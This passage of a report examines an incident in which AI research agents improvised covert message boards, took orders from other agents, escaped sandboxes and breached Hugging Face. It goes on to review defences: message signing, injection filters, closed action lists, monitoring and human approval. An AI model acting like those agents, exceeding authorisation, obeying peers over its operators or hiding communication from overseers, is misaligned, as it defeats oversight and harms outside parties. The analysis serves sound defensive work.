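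Orders from other agents sometimes overrode an agent's judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that nobody had authorised this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents refused to take part. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

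The messages in this case came from other agents in the same tests, not from an outside attacker as in the experiments with poisoned logs. The recipients had little way to verify this, because anyone who could write to the repository could use any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show which agent had sent an order, but no agent on the board had the authority to give orders.

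### Whether the attack needed communication

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments depended on agents risking failure at their own task so that others could learn from the result. The failed attempt of 8 May and the success of 26 May also support this view.

Other evidence suggests that a few agents might have broken in without any help from the rest. Tens of thousands were running, two independently broke out of their sandboxes to the machine underneath on 9 July, and individual agents made the crucial discoveries about Hugging Face. Running the same test with and without a shared channel would help show whether the agents needed to communicate, but METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the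 coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The board's effect on the scale of the attack is clearer. Without it, 700 agents would have had to find the same credentials and weakness separately.

### Why staff missed it

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents before the break-in. An internal team saw the message board in late May. On 27 June, the staff who answered the alert recognised that agents were using the repository to communicate and let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and treated the problem as compromised software. They repaired the software and reported the flaw to its maker, and the tests resumed two days later.

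According to OpenAI, on 5 July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board, or did not appreciate the significance of agents communicating with one another. The repair addressed only what the agents had done to the repository. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks the first board existed, and agents running on that model built the second one.

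OpenAI does not explain the decision of 27 June. The alert concerned a scan of the internal network, and it may have looked harmless because scanning is ordinary in a test where an agent has been told to hack something. A SOC has a similar problem. Its agents handle malware and query sensitive systems every day, so a monitor that looks for suspicious actions will flag many legitimate ones.

The shared credentials probably made matters worse because they hid which agent had written or read a file. The messages looked like the files and folder names that a package repository normally contains.

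OpenAI had also invested in software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. The software covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that OpenAI's employees used, but not these tests. The agents in the tests often described plainly what they were doing. For example, one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". It trains its models to divide up work and exchange results through an official tool open only to agents working on the same task. In July, agents with different tasks built their own channel. The distinction between official channels and ones that agents build themselves is reasonable, and it is the one that matters for a SOC, where an approved channel can have fixed members and a complete record.

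However, OpenAI believes the models improvised channels because they generalised from their training with the official tool, which makes the two kinds of communication harder to separate. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Developers who train agents to collaborate may therefore also need to train them to recognise when they shouldn't.

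OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. A SOC is unlikely to run thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, but it can easily give an agent an impossible task, such as an investigation that depends on logs an intruder has deleted.

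OpenAI claims that safeguards used in its products could have prevented the break-in. After the incident, it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its public models use, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary. METR did not assess this question but thinks the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

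The filters would be of little use in security operations, however, because they would block authorized work along with forbidden work. OpenAI says the filters would have flagged the agents' answers to ExploitGym as unsafe, even though hacking was the purpose of the test.

The other claim is that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in, understood that agents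 were exchanging messages, and did not stop the test.

### Remedies

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research sandboxes' access to the repository. It later removed the repository from the sandboxes. It stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, but four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Its longer-term measures were at different stages when it published its reports.

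| Weakness | Remedy | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach shared services and, through them, the internet | Stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network controls, and restricted or replaced services | Partly in place |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during the tests | Mandatory monitoring of tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Required |
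| Staff let a test continue after an alert | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In place; automatic shutdown still in development |
| Warnings did not reach the right people | Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | In development |
| Agents accepted goals from other agents | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | In development |

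OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold at that point, while other research slowly resumed under the new controls.

The 30-minute rule is the most direct response to what went wrong on 27 June, because a test now stops unless someone establishes that it can continue. Previously, someone had to decide to stop it. The escalation rules matter just as much, since the team that saw the board in May needed to know that it was worth reporting. These rules were among the measures OpenAI had not finished.

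### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Critics first objected to how little OpenAI had disclosed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July while the company promised a technical report. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details for others to study. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes the first disclosure as more a PR announcement than an admission of fault.

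That disclosure gives Hutchins some support. In it, OpenAI stressed how capable its models were and credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but did not mention that the agents had communicated with one another. OpenAI first revealed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

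The August reports answered many of the questions, but Forlini still found gaps. She writes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company did not know for about a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's report is less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July, and it omits the agents' instructions. METR describes some of these instructions, reporting that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents therefore had no reason to think that OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

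OpenAI's two August accounts also differ on its own responsibility. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account it writes that they "should have". OpenAI accepts only in the second wording that its staff made a mistake. It says it is still reviewing how they handled those signals. Until it explains why a team that had identified the message board before the break-in let the test continue, other organisations can copy its technical fixes but will learn much less from that decision.

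## Tests of safeguards, and official guidance

A safeguard on communication between agents can check who sent a message, what it contains, what the receiving agent may do with it, or whether a person approves the result. Engineers already know how to check the sender, but checking the content is much harder.

### Who sent a message

An agent can sign a message with a private key that only it holds. The receiver uses the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A signature alone does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine order to disconnect a laptop and sending it again a week later. Designers therefore add a timestamp or a number that the receiver accepts only once.

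In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand recommend that developers give every agent its own keys and refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. They also recommend that agents authenticate every call to one another with mutual TLS, which encrypts a connection and requires both ends to prove their identity. The agencies say this ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender can't later deny sending a message. That claim is too strong, because mutual TLS protects the connection but leaves no signed copy of the message. To prove later who sent a command, an investigator would need signed commands, which the agencies recommend separately.

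These checks would stop an impostor with a copied agent card or an attacker who alters messages in transit. But if an approved agent repeated a false claim from a log, its message would still carry a valid signature. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code. An agent fooled by prompt injection would also pass this check, because the injection changes only the text the model reads.

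Verified identity can delay the discovery of an attack. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

The main drawback is the work of managing the keys. Someone has to issue them, replace them regularly and withdraw them when an agent is shut down, which is harder if agents create short-lived helpers. Sharing one key among several agents saves work, but then the logs can't show which agent acted, as happened with the shared credentials at OpenAI.

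### What a message contains

A source label travels with a piece of data and records where it came from. In the Lisbon case, the logging software could mark the browser string as written by an outsider, and a program could then reject marked text as evidence of approval. In stricter designs, anything derived from marked text is marked too. Yang and colleagues describe Maris, a system that checks messages and tool calls between agents against a policy before they go through. It can check only the traffic that passes through its monitors, so it could miss messages hidden in folder names, like those in the OpenAI incident.

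Summaries are hard to label precisely because a program can't reliably tell which source influenced which word, so the safe choice is to mark the whole summary. If one log row in ten contained an outsider's text, a summary of eleven rows would have a 69 per cent chance of covering at least one of them. After a few hand-offs, nearly everything in an investigation would be marked, and a rule that blocked marked text would stop the work. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, call for tests of whether labels survive summarising and retrieval.

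Designers can also restrict what a message can contain. A verdict field that accepts only "malicious", "harmless" or "unsure" cannot carry an instruction, though the verdict can still be wrong. This format leaves out context, and adding a free-text field for notes would bring the risk back. Limiting answers to a fixed set also gave mixed results in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiments.

A filter is meant to recognise hostile text and block it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an agent that analyses security incidents and proposes responses. A model checks each record before it reaches the agent's main model, and is meant to distinguish records that describe an attack from those that contain orders to the agent. It also checks the main model's answers for personal data and details of the company's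 network.

The researchers tested the filter on 200 hostile items and 1,000 harmless log lines, running both the filter and the agent on the same small open-weight model. The model recognised 50 of the hostile items without the filter, while the system with the filter caught 189 and wrongly blocked one harmless line. The researchers also tried two ways to reduce the resources the filter needed.

| Set-up | Hostile items detected | False alarms | Model calls per record | Median time |
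|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 s |
| Simple text check, then full filter | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Smaller model first, full filter only if suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

At its measured rates, the full filter would miss 55 of 1,000 hostile items and raise 100 false alarms on 100,000 harmless ones. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 30 to 95 misses and about 3 to 560 false alarms.

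Hostile text is also rare in most logs. If a log held 100,000 harmless records and ten hostile ones, the filter would catch nine or ten of the hostile ones and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. The main model never sees a blocked record, so a SOC would need to send blocked records to a person. Otherwise an intruder could plant crude hostile text to get a record blocked and keep the agent from analysing the evidence in it.

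The test probably overstates how well the filter works, because of the hostile items chosen. The researchers took forbidden chatbot requests from public collections, placed them inside log records and disguised some of them. Only ten items, which carried a fake system marker, resembled the false claims of authority that fooled models in other experiments. Of the eleven hostile items the filter missed, ten were requests it classed as ambiguous, which suggests that it would miss plausible lies more often than blatant orders.

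The test set was also fixed, so nobody revised an attack after seeing what the filter caught. Pasquini and colleagues' tool for removing outsiders' text has not been tested against attacks revised in this way either.

The full filter is also slow. At the median time per alert, the researchers' single desktop-class machine would take about 39 hours to process 10,000 alerts. Better hardware would reduce this time, but each harmless record would still need three model calls.

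### What the receiving agent may do

Koutidis and colleagues' second safeguard works even if the filter fails. The model can only choose from a closed list of actions: block an address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script built from a template. It also names the target. An ordinary program then does the rest:

1. It checks that the action is on the list.
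2. It checks that the target has the right format, for example that an address is a valid address.
3. It builds the command from a template and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters.

The model never writes a command itself, so an attacker can't get one executed by planting it in a log, as in LogJack.

In a live test with three kinds of simulated attack, the researchers injected 54 alerts and the agent proposed 41 actions. In 36 of these, it correctly proposed blocking the address behind a password-guessing attack. In one, it proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected that proposal. In the other four, it proposed blocking the address of an intruder who was misusing a valid account, but it never proposed disabling the account.

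Koutidis and colleagues count this last error as contained, because blocking an address is on the approved list. This is generous because, although the agent did nothing dangerous, the intruder could have logged in again from another address. All 41 actions were waiting for human approval and none ran, so the test also doesn't show how the system would perform on its own.

Even with a closed list of actions, an attacker can still influence which target the agent chooses. The format check can confirm that a target is an address, but not whether it belongs to an intruder or to the company's payroll server, so hostile text could cause an outage through a valid action. The system limits the damage by capping the number of actions per cycle and enforcing a pause before it repeats one. A list of machines that the agent may never touch would help further. The closed list also prevents the agent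 from installing a patch or restoring a configuration unless someone extends the list or approves the work.

Isolation applies the same idea to the whole system. In their survey of research up to June 2026, Jing and colleagues identify five boundaries, which separate an agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. Each connection should have set limits on trust, authority, capability and stored information. A message that crosses a boundary is a violation only if it exceeds those limits, and an investigation should start with the first limit exceeded.

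Suppose the coordinating agent in the Lisbon case closes the alert because it believes a false claim in the browser string. The first failure came before the link between the two agents, when the system treated an outsider's text as fact. A safeguard on the link alone would leave that weakness in place.

To protect links between agents, the survey by Jing and colleagues favours separate memory, separate privileges and monitoring that takes the network's layout into account. They suggest that these measures may stay effective for longer than general prompt filters, but they ran no tests. They also find research on isolation between agents less systematic than research on user prompts. Attacks on ChatDev by He and colleagues offer some support for separation, since they never succeeded through the two agents that had no part in the coding. But an agent that can't see another's memory may repeat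 its work or miss the connection between two events.

### Monitoring of whole chains

A monitor needs access to the messages, tool calls and memory changes of all the agents involved to catch a forbidden task split into harmless-looking requests. G-Safeguard, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues review, looks for unusual patterns in how agents interact. Another, SAIGuard, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can block the message before delivery.

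An early warning is much more useful than a late one, because once an agent has saved hostile text or passed on a credential, someone has to find every copy and withdraw any access that came from it. Yang and colleagues found fewer direct evaluations of this kind of recovery than of prevention or containment. Their review and the one by Jing and colleagues also give few test results for source labels and chain monitors, so neither review establishes how well these defenses would work against an attacker who adapts.

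The five countries' agencies recommend recording all exchanges between agents in a single audit log and keeping agents in areas without write access to the logs. They acknowledge that long reasoning and repeated context make such logs large and hard to search. A SOC has tools and staff for searching large logs, so it is better placed than most organisations to manage such logs, though it would also have to protect the log itself.

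### What a person must approve

The agencies recommend human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should also review every request to delete logs.

Approval takes time that a SOC may not have. Koutidis and colleagues' agent took 19 to 58 seconds to get from an alert to a proposed action. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of its 41 proposals, reviewing them all would take nearly three and a half hours. However, 36 of the proposals were to block one address and four were to block another, so grouping identical requests would have left the analyst only three decisions.

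Whether to wait also depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *W* the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the person would always decide correctly, acting at once is better on average when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *W*)

Suppose that waiting for an analyst allows $20,000 of extra damage. If disconnecting one laptop by mistake costs $500, the agent should act at once when *p* is above 2.4 per cent. If the target is a payment server and a mistaken shutdown costs $100,000, the threshold is 83 per cent. A SOC can therefore let agents disconnect laptops automatically and still require approval for servers.

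Hostile text complicates this, because an attacker can use it to raise the agent's estimate of *p*. Wrongly disconnecting one laptop does little harm, but wrongly disconnecting two hundred causes an outage. Requiring a person to approve further actions once the agent has taken a set number automatically would keep most of the speed and limit the damage.

Showing the analyst the original record beside the agent's proposal would make approval more reliable, although it takes longer to read.

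The agencies suggest having several agents, instead of a person, approve actions with moderate stakes. The evidence for this is weak, since agents that work from the same information can agree on the same mistake, as they did in the October 2026 triage study.

### What governments have published

The joint guidance of 1 May 2026 was the first from these five countries specifically on AI agents, according to the law firm Crowell's client note *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). For communication between agents, the guidance covers authentication, signed commands, checks that messages are intact and recent, strict controls on hand-offs, and logging. It reports no tests of these measures.

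It also states that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Triage agents in a SOC read employees' login records and may influence whether a real attack goes unnoticed, so a strict reading would rule out much of the work that security teams now give them.

On 24 July, after the OpenAI incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive, writing that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and to secure communications between agents. A SOC could follow both documents fairly closely by starting with agents that can read and report but not act, although the logs they read would still be sensitive.

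NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) deals more directly with what went wrong at OpenAI. It recommends that developers limit communication between agents to intended channels, use infrastructure only once where possible, and look for unauthorised channels before agents find them. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the three US agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, on the grounds that an adversary instructed the agent. The definition therefore leaves out the main threat to a SOC's agents, though many of the recommended controls would still help a SOC.

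NIST's other work on agents is mostly at an early stage:

- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project with a concept paper from August 2025, would adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026.) In October 2026, NIST still listed systems with several agents only as a proposed use case.
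- NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks companies how they identify agents and which standards need to change.
- In a blog post in August, NIST argued that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. A second post followed in October.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them. It is open for comment until 18 December.

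None of these documents binds a private company. The October practices are explicitly voluntary, and the five countries' guidance consists of recommendations. The control overlays could eventually have more force within the US government, because federal agencies must already apply controls from the NIST catalogue to their own systems. Crowell predicts that compliance expectations will rise anyway and advises companies to keep records of how they have reduced the risks.
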